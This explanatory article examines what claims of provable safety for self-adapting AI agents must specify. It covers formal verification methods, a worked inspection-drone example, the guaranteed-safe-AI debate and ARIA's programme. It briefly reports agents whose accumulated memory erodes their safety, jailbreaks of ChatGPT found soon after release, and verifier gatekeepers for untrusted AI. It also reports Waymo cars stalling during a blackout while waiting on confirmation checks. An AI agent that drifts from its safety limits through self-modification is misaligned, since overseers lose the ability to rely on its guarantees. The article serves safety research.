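# Claims of provable safety for adaptive AI agents in mission-critical use, and the evidence they require

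## What a claim of provable safety has to specify

Provable safety means that a developer can show by mathematical proof, and not only by testing, that a computer system will stay within stated limits. Engineers have long used such proofs on microchips and flight controllers, whose design does not change from day to day. Some developers and researchers now claim provable safety for AI agents that keep learning after deployment. They argue that such an agent's design can make it safe enough for work in which failure has severe consequences.

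A claim that an agent is "provably safe" is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the property and the mathematical model of the environment that the proof covers. If the agent later changes, the proof may no longer apply to it.

### Agents that change in service

An AI agent makes plans and carries them out over several steps with little human oversight, for example by editing files, ordering goods or steering a vehicle. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. The agent framework is the software around one or more models. It plans, calls tools, stores memory and accepts changes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng et al., 2025) found that most agents still ran on manually written configurations that stayed the same after deployment.

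An adaptive agent is one whose weights, memory, instructions, tools or code change after deployment. Weights are the numbers inside the model, which further training changes. Memory holds records of earlier tasks, which the framework retrieves and gives to the model when a similar task comes up. Instructions include the standing prompt and any rules about the order of work. Tools are programs the agent can call, and some agents write new ones. Code is the framework's own program, such as the part that picks a route. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses a similar division (model, memory, tool and workflow) and warns that an agent can create new weaknesses along any of these paths without an attacker.

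An agent whose weights are fixed can still change if its memory grows. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests how this affects safety by holding the language model constant and letting only an external memory grow. The household part of the experiment measured how often a separate set of harmful instructions succeeded before and after agents built up experience on harmless chores. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a review of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that experience from harmless tasks can reduce safety, both on the web and in embodied settings. They attribute this to stored information changing its role. A remark that is harmless in one conversation may be unsafe as a permanent memory, and critically unsafe once the framework has turned it into a working rule.

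Chen and colleagues separate the step that proposes a change from the step that commits it. A procedure called an update gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Good results on last week's tasks show that a change is useful, but not that it is safe to reuse everywhere. They want a safety check each time the agent moves from one version to the next, and another when the new version uses what it has stored.

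### Mission-critical and safety-critical

A function is mission-critical if its failure defeats the purpose of the operation, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. However, NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, part of the agency's software rules, also classifies anything that could lead to mission failure as safety-critical, so a function with that label in a NASA document does not necessarily put lives at risk.

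A system that responds to trouble by stopping can protect itself and still fail to do its job. NASA's Juno probe, in orbit around Jupiter, has a safe mode that shuts down everything inessential and points the antenna at Earth. The probe entered this mode in October 2016, before a close pass of the planet. JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* reports that it was healthy and had behaved as expected, but all its instruments were off and the planned data collection did not happen. JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) describes a similar event in April 2025, when safe mode worked as designed and the probe lost the use of its instruments for the rest of a flyby.

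Stopping on a road may not be safe. When a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's explanation, reported by Smart Cities Dive, was that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but can first ask for a confirmation check, and the company could not keep up with the requests. Asking before proceeding is a sensible precaution for one car, but when a whole fleet did it during a blackout, the cars failed their mission and created a hazard.

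Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. A claim about a mission-critical agent therefore has to cover both the harm the agent must avoid and the work it must still get done. Specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving things about systems, call these requirements safety and liveness. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) define safety as the property that bad things never happen and liveness as the property that good things eventually happen.

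### The six parts of a guarantee

In an invented example, a power company flies a drone along its lines to photograph pylons and insulators. The drone must keep clear of people. Between flights, it uses records of earlier flights to revise its planner, the program that chooses the route, so that it can cover more pylons on one battery charge. The planner does not change during a flight. Developers already have such machines in mind. *Autonomous Systems*, a page about a framework called the Adaptive Utility Agent, addresses builders of drones and inspection robots.

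A guarantee is a statement that a named system has a named property in a named environment, with a stated probability and duration, if stated assumptions hold. For the drone it could read like this:

| Part | The inspection drone's guarantee |
|---|---|
| System | One airframe with its sensors, person detector, flight controller and update gate, all in a recorded configuration; planner version 1 and every later version that the update gate accepts |
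| Property | From take-off to landing, the drone stays at least 10 metres from every person |
| Environment | Rural power lines, in daylight, without rain or fog, in wind of up to 10 metres per second |
| Probability | At least 99.9% that no breach occurs in the whole period |
| Duration | 1,000 flights of at most 30 minutes each |
| Assumptions | The detector locates every person within 40 metres of the drone, to within 1 metre; nobody moves faster than 8 metres per second; the crew does the scheduled maintenance; nobody tampers with the hardware or software |

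Claims of this form predate AI agents. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the wording of an international standard for safety-related systems, which defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions under stated conditions within a stated period. This definition covers everything in the table except the assumptions. Those appear in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), a standard on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link claims about a system to evidence.

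A claim of provable safety has to specify the system, the property, the environment and the assumptions, because a developer can use any omission to explain away a failure. Suppose the drone passes four metres from a walker. If the claim didn't identify the system, the developer can reply that the planner had changed since the proof. If it named no property beyond "safe", the two sides can argue over whether a near miss counts. A breach in fog refutes a claim that includes fog but is irrelevant to one that excludes it, so a claim that doesn't specify the environment is neither true nor false. If the assumptions weren't listed, the developer can respond to any accident by adding an assumption that didn't hold.

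A claim of provable safety has to define the boundary of the system with particular care. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter could count as part of the AI system or as one of the controls around it, depending on where the boundary is drawn. If a guarantee covers the model and the filter together, it does not show that the model is safe without the filter.

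A claim of provable safety has to specify both a probability and the duration it covers. If each flight independently has a 99.9% chance of being clean, the chance of 1,000 clean flights in a row is only about 37%. The drone's guarantee sets 99.9% for the whole series, which comes to roughly one breach per million flights. If the developer omits the duration, nobody can tell which of these guarantees is meant. A single breach in 1,000 flights neither contradicts nor supports a claim that gives no probability.

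Environments also change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, so a safety estimate from earlier miles might no longer hold. A new cycle path under the line might have the same effect for the drone, since a fast cyclist exceeds 8 metres per second.

Published claims often fall well short of this form. Fang and colleagues propose as their first "law" that self-evolving agents must maintain safety and stability during any modification. This is a reasonable design aim, though they say current systems are far from the full capabilities it would require. As a guarantee, it specifies the system and the property only loosely and omits the other four parts.

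### Specification, environment model and verifier

Nobody can prove the drone's guarantee until its parts are stated mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. Researchers dispute how widely this approach can be applied.

The specification is the exact, checkable statement of the behaviour required or forbidden. For the drone, it states that the distance dᵢ(t) to every person i is at least 10 metres at every moment t of a flight. The environment model, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, is the mathematical description of the world against which the developer proves the property. Here it would contain equations for how wind pushes the drone and a rule for how people move. The rule can allow every path a person could take at less than 8 metres per second, so the model need not predict where anyone will go, but the proof must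 then hold for all of those paths. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that fails to meet the specification, so one that rejects every system is sound but useless.

Writing the specification is harder than the drone example suggests. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two official driving handbooks from Singapore. One advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids crossing a double white line. A car that meets a badly parked vehicle on a narrow road with such a line cannot obey both. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. A planner that never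 lets the drone take off would pass verification against the clearance rule. Only validation would reveal that the company also needed a second specification requiring photographs of every pylon.

In the formal version, a guaranteed safe system consists of four elements, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The model m turns a state of the world and an action into a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainty cannot be expressed as a single number. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for π and m lies in a permitted range.

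None of these elements includes the real drone or the real wind. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the drone makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, a 30-minute flight has 18,000 steps and the bound is about 98.2%. Over 1,000 flights, the bound falls practically to zero. The drone may still perform well, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. To support a 99.9% guarantee over all 1,000 flights, ε could be no larger than about one in 18 billion.

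If an agent adapts, the claim must specify what π includes. Because the policy takes the whole history as input, π can include both the agent and its learning rule, but the verifier must then cover everything the agent might ever learn. Otherwise, each revision of the planner is a new π that needs its own verification result. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

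### Four claims behind "provable by design"

A developer who calls an agent provable by design may mean only that one component has a proof. The drone's flight controller, for instance, might provably follow any route to within half a metre. Proofs about individual components do not by themselves show that the whole system is safe. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with a path planner, a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle. Each was straightforward on its own. On a sharp turn into traffic, however, the steering limit pushed the car off its path and the safety system braked. The lower speed then tightened the steering limit further, so the car could end up stopping and starting in the middle of the junction.

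Provable safety can also mean that the system blocks a forbidden action. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks proposed actions during operation, could refuse any command that would take the drone within 10 metres of a detected person. Dalrymple and colleagues think narrow limits like this are achievable early. Their examples include hardware that provably works only inside a set area and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But the claim covers only commands and detections, so it does not rule out a gust carrying the drone towards someone.

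For an adaptive agent, "provable safety" may mean that no change takes effect without a certificate, which is a proof that the verifier can check. The drone's update gate would then block a new planner until it came with a proof that it satisfies the clearance rule. The idea predates language-model agents. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) proposed a drone architecture that automatically generates controllers and guarantees a correct transition from the old mission goals to the new ones. Any error in the specification or the environment model carries over into the certificate, and a gate that applies the same faulty model to every revision will repeat the same mistake.

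Buyers and the public usually hear the broadest claim, that the whole system is safe in the world. That claim can be false even when all three narrower claims are true. Suppose a repair worker hangs in a harness behind the crossarm of a pylon, and the drone's detector, which was trained on pictures of people on the ground, misses him. The flight controller follows its route exactly as proved. The monitor receives no position for the worker, so it blocks nothing. Planner version 7 has a valid certificate. The drone passes two metres from the worker's head. The guarantee in the table still holds, because it applied only if the detector located every person within 40 metres, but the claim that the drone is safe around people is false.

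## Mathematical proofs about an agent that stays fixed

If the power company never lets its inspection drone revise the planner, the drone is a fixed system, and its developers can choose among four established methods of proof.

| Method | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model with a finite number of states, and a property such as "always" or "eventually" something | Confirmation that the property holds however the model runs, or a sequence of steps that breaks it |
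| Theorem proving | Definitions, assumptions and a statement, all in a formal logic | A proof that a small program can check; a failed search settles nothing |
| Reachability analysis | Starting states, equations of motion, limits on disturbances, a time limit and a set of unsafe states | A region containing every state the system can reach; if it includes no unsafe state, the system is safe |
| Neural-network verification | A network with its weights, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs | A proof for every input in the range, an input that violates the condition, or "unknown" |

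### How the four methods work

Model checking is an exhaustive search of the states a system can reach. The developers might describe the drone's control program by its mode (flying, braking or hovering), whether the detector reports a person nearby, and whether a braking command is waiting. The model checker starts from the initial state and lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, until no new ones appear. It checks each state against the required property, for example that the drone never flies on with a person nearby and no braking command waiting. If the property is that something eventually happens, such as the drone photographing each pylon, the model checker looks for a loop of states that the drone could repeat forever without taking the photograph.

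When several programs run side by side, the search covers every order in which their steps can occur, while testers can try only a few. But the number of possible states doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, reaching about a billion at thirty variables, so engineers usually check a simplified model of the program.

With theorem proving, a single proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every speed at which the drone can fly, without visiting states one by one. A person or a program writes the proof as a chain of steps, and a small checking program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The method has worked on real software. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but adds that the effort such proofs require has historically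 scaled poorly with system size.

Reachability analysis suits physical movement. The tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and computes a region containing everywhere the drone could be a moment later, in any wind the model permits. It repeats this until the time limit. Exact regions are usually impossible to compute, so the tool encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is sound because if everything in the larger shape satisfies the property, so does everything in the true region. The drawback is that the tool can raise false alarms, because an enclosing box may overlap with unsafe states that the drone can never reach.

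Neural-network verifiers apply the same idea to the layers of a network. For the drone's person detector, the input range might be one photograph in which every pixel may become slightly brighter or darker, and the condition might be that the detector still reports a person. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how a verifier calculates upper and lower bounds for the outputs. The simplest technique, interval arithmetic, carries an interval through each layer, and they use a small example to show why this is imprecise. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −4 to 4, but their sum is always 2x₁, which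 lies between −2 and 2. A technique called CROWN takes more computation, but it expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs and finds the exact range here.

Many networks also contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could have either sign, the verifier encloses both possibilities between straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a positive input to the unit and one with a negative input, and recompute the bounds for each. This procedure, called branch and bound, gives a definite answer if it has enough time, but in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all of them. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov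 and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes.

### What neural-network verifiers could handle in 2026

The field's standard early test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input. In 2017, researchers used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Some checks took days, and others never finished.

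The same problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The main track had grown from the 16 sets of problems that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, listed a year earlier to 24 sets with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Its results varied widely between tasks:

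| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

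A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the table had 18 proofs out of 18, while no tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Verification is also getting faster. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports calculating bounds for a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, although bounds prove a property only if they are tight enough.

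For the drone, the proofs' coverage matters more than their number. Each VGG-16 problem concerns one image and specified changes to its pixels, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. A similar proof for the person detector would show that slight changes to a particular photograph cannot make the detector miss the person in it. It would not show that the detector finds a repair worker hanging behind a crossarm, because the proof covers only pictures close to that photograph. To prove that the detector finds the person in any picture that contains one, the developers would need a mathematical definition of all such pictures, which nobody has.

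Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for provable robustness that classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 66% of the images that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. Some of the remaining images have counterexamples, and the verifier ran out of time on others.

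Language models, on which most AI agents depend, are even harder to prove safe. A safety claim about images can cover small changes to a photograph, but one about text usually has to cover very different sentences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only observe a model's answers may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 fragments. The paper concludes that a proof needs a set of inputs with a usable mathematical structure, such as all sentences that fit a certain grammar.

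Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to individual layers of small language models to find out how far a simplified network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, could depart from the layer itself when synonyms replaced words in the input. They obtained bounds for single layers, but write that the verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the next word predicted by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 21% of cases. Many such changes may be harmless, but if a model's answer does depend on the choice of synonym, a developer can't prove otherwise with a stronger verifier.

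So a developer cannot currently prove much about the language model at the centre of an agent. Proofs are more practical for the ordinary software and physical controls around it, or for a single plan the model has produced.

### A correct proof and an unsafe drone

A braking rule for the drone is simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose the drone flies at speed v towards a person who is standing still. After it detects the person, a time t passes before it begins to brake, and it covers a distance of v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is:

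d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 8 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds and a braking rate of 4 m/s², the drone travels 2 metres before it brakes and 8 metres while braking, or 10 metres in total. The guarantee also requires 10 metres of clearance, so the drone has to react when the person is 20 metres away.

In the formula, stopping distance increases with speed and delay and decreases with braking rate, so the worst case is the highest speed, the longest delay and the weakest braking. A theorem prover can use this to show that the drone stops within 10 metres at every speed up to 8 m/s, with every delay up to 0.25 seconds and every braking rate of at least 4 m/s².

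If a tailwind reduces the braking rate to 3 m/s², the drone still travels 2 metres before it brakes, but it then needs 10.7 metres to stop, or 12.7 metres in total. It comes to rest 7.3 metres from the person, which breaches the clearance rule. The proof is still correct, but the theorem applies only to braking rates of at least 4 m/s², so it does not cover this flight. If the wind was below the guarantee's limit of 10 metres per second, the error is in the environment model's assumption that the drone could brake at 4 m/s² in any permitted wind.

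The developers could prove the rule again for braking rates down to 3 m/s² and make the drone react at 22.7 metres. They would then need evidence that no permitted wind reduces the rate below 3 m/s². That evidence has to come from measurements of the drone in flight.

### Faults outside the proved part

NASA encountered this problem in May 1999, when an AI program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe for an experiment in autonomy. It planned the probe's activities on board and carried them out. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker on part of the component that executed the plans, and had found five errors in how parallel tasks interacted. During the flight, Remote Agent deadlocked. One task checked whether an event had occurred and, since it hadn't, prepared to wait for it. The event occurred between the check and the wait, so the task waited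 for a signal it had already missed. The researchers had found the same type of error in 1997, but this one was in code they had not model-checked. Ground tests had also missed it, because it depended on exact timing.

Systems with much fuller proofs have similar gaps. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved the implementations correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved program to its surroundings, such as the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the communication protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that proofs are reliable for the parts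 of a system they cover, and that a verified system can still fail in ordinary use.

Errors also came from the verifiers themselves in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from another tool, nnenum. The winner had one, and the tools in second and third place, Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. A newcomer called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These figures combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how often a tool approved a network that it should have rejected. Still, a verifier is sound only if its code is correct, which a mathematical argument for its method does not establish.

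The proof and the product can also use different arithmetic. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Earlier competitions tolerated small numerical differences when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed most of this ambiguity, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

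### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should build advanced AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans, and that no other approach guarantees control. Their argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI could design a program and write a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker could reject the program if the proof were wrong. People would not have to trust the AI or understand how it produced the program and proof.

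Dalrymple and colleagues base their case partly on the weakness of testing. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models more than it supports formal proof, because bridge engineers achieved most of that improvement with approximate theories, measured material strengths and generous safety margins.

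In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that the environment model differs from the real world. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose software guarantee covered certain programming errors but not the physical process of landing on Mars or a short circuit in the computer. He also argues that a proof about physical events would need detailed data on the starting conditions, and that any guarantee would at best hold for short periods.

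In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the proposal from a software engineer's perspective. He maintains a widely used program-testing tool and supports formal methods as one approach among several, but he considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify. He also thinks that using an environment model only shifts the developer's problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. As an extreme case, he cites a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesisers should have to prove their products safe for humans, which would require knowledge of biology that nobody has.

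A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The co-author accepts that guarantees apply to a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which doesn't require knowing the precise value or the full starting conditions. The drone's model similarly limits only how fast people move. The co-author also argues that certainty and guesswork are not the only options, because a proof can show that an event never happens, that its probability is at most 1%, or that an estimate will approach the right answer with more computing time. Guarantees that cover only a short period can still be useful if verification is repeated, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

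The drone's braking rule partly supports this reply. The assumption that the drone brakes at 3 m/s² or more is the kind of cautious bound proposed. It spares the developers from predicting each gust, so Dickson's demand for detailed starting conditions is too strong. But the assumption that the drone brakes at 4 m/s² or more was also a bound, and it was false, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that someone must show that the bound holds in reality.

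How hard it is to describe the world accurately enough for a proof depends on the subject. Engineers can measure a drone's braking rate in a wind tunnel. They can also prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, because this only requires comparing sequences. But proving that a new sequence cannot harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body. The two sides therefore disagree less about the logic of proofs than about how much of the world people can describe with bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

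Ladner and Althoff's work shows that Hatfield-Dodds's objection about model size still holds for complete language models, but the objection does not rule out every form of guaranteed safe AI. In the arrangement the reply describes, a verifier checks the AI's output before it can affect the world. The drone company could check that each planned route keeps far enough from every known person, without proving anything about the planner. The company would then depend on its map of where people are and its model of how the drone moves.

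### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

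The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a funding competition shortly before applications closed. The winning team would have developed specialised machine-learning systems for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

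In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general chat service, in case developers did not make high-risk models openly available. The agency concluded that events had disproved this possibility. Existing projects on physical systems continued, and ARIA said it might extend a few of them. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

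In the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely in the near term. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware. A funding call that closed on July 1 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. Physical systems such as power grids remain a later goal, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

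ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software provides, so the change does not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But it moves the work to an area where the environment is easier to describe. A firewall handles messages in a known format, and engineers can state exactly which ones it should block. A power grid depends on weather, ageing equipment and human behaviour, which are harder to describe. Success with firewalls would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods can guarantee the safety of a drone.

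### What cheaper proofs change

In the past, few developers could afford the expert labour that formal proof required. AI can now do much of that work. Researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI programming agent, Claude Code, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that specialists had developed over many years. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track without an incorrect result.

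Once a theorem prover accepts an AI-written proof, anyone can check it again with a small, independent program. But the competition does not yet require neural-network verifiers to provide such a proof when they report that a property holds, so users of Vibecheck rely on its code and its record in tests. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. These proofs would let people use an AI-written verifier without trusting it.

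If proofs come to require little work, developers can attempt them for larger systems, repeat them whenever a system changes, and use them to find out which assumptions matter. Suppose the power company wants its drone to react at 22 metres. The drone then has 12 metres to stop and travels 2 of them before it brakes, so the braking rate must be at least 3.2 m/s². An AI could derive such limits for hundreds of combinations of speed, load and delay, so the company would know what to measure.

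The measurements do not become easier in the same way. An AI can prove that the drone stops in time if it brakes at 3.2 m/s², but the proof does not show whether the drone can brake that hard in a strong tailwind. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proof-writing speeds up. The programme is funding tools to help people examine them, which might reveal hidden assumptions or produce examples that a specification fails to cover.

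The braking rule has such an omission, because it limits how far the drone travels before it stops but not how far the wind pushes it afterwards. A drone that stops exactly 10 metres from a worker satisfies the rule and can still drift closer. An AI assistant might notice this and propose a rule for hovering. The company would still have to decide how much drift is acceptable and fly the drone in gusts to measure how much it drifts.

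## Proofs that have to hold while the agent changes

The power company now lets the drone revise its planner again. The developers have proved that the drone stops at least 10 metres from a person at every speed up to 8 metres per second, provided that it starts to react when the person is 22.7 metres away and brakes at 3 m/s² or more. After a month of flights, the learning program raises the cruising speed to 9 metres per second so that the drone can photograph more pylons on one charge. At that speed the drone travels 2.25 metres before it brakes and 13.5 metres while braking, so it stops about 7 metres from the person. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the revised planner, which flies faster than 8 metres per second.

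A safety proof covers only the version of the agent it describes, and changing a single number in the agent can break the proven property. Developers can prove the property again after each change, or allow only changes that cannot break it. If neither is practical, they can accept a small chance of error at each update and keep the total chance across all updates below a fixed limit.

### Proving the property again

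*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes how agents can re-verify their plans each time they learn. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human is too general to check, so Gordon replaces it with specific properties, such as never deleting a user's file. Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of states, which a model checker examines before deployment. When the agent changes its plan in the field to cope with new conditions, the model checker examines the new plan. If the checker finds a violation, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

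Gordon's main example is a planetary mission in which one rover collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. A change to one rover's plan can disrupt the coordination of all three, so the model checker has to examine their joint behaviour, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon also describes a similar failure caused by a change people made. In 1991, when New York's electric utilities were short of power, AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The resulting overload cut AT&T's own power, and the failure spread through its communications network to air traffic control.

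Re-verification has to be fast if the agent is waiting to act. Gordon therefore developed methods that re-examine only the parts of a plan that a change can affect. In tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, extends the idea to an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine searches for a proof that a rewrite would raise its expected utility, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goals, and makes the rewrite only if it finds one. If its axioms are true, every rewrite it makes is an improvement. But it must miss infinitely many real improvements, because no fixed system of proof can establish every true statement about what programs do. And because the proof is about utility, it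 would protect people near the drone only if the utility function gave their safety enough weight.

A new proof also needs an environment model that is still accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data include none of the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that relied on this model would approve the route, so Delgrange wants the verifier to mark rarely visited routes as uncertified. A method called safe policy improvement partly addresses this problem. It accepts an update only if the new version is an improvement under every environment model that fits the data so far. According to Delgrange, the method works for small problems with a lot of recorded data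 but does not yet scale to general ones.

### Allowing only changes that need no new proof

Gordon also proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of property, so an agent can make those changes without rechecking those properties. For example, if an update only deletes routes from the drone's list of verified routes, it cannot create a new way of approaching a person, so the clearance rule still holds. But the update could delete the only route to some of the pylons, so the company would still have to check that the drone can photograph them all.

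*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) applies a similar restriction to a simulated agent that manages stock. The agent follows a finite list of rules, and an update can only add a rule, delete one or change its priority. Garrone then tests each repair in simulations that were not used to choose it. A single edit repaired one type of failure, but the procedure rejected other repairs because they broke a limit elsewhere. No single edit could fix failures caused by a shortage of resources. The restriction makes each change easy to inspect, but the evidence that a change is safe still comes from simulation.

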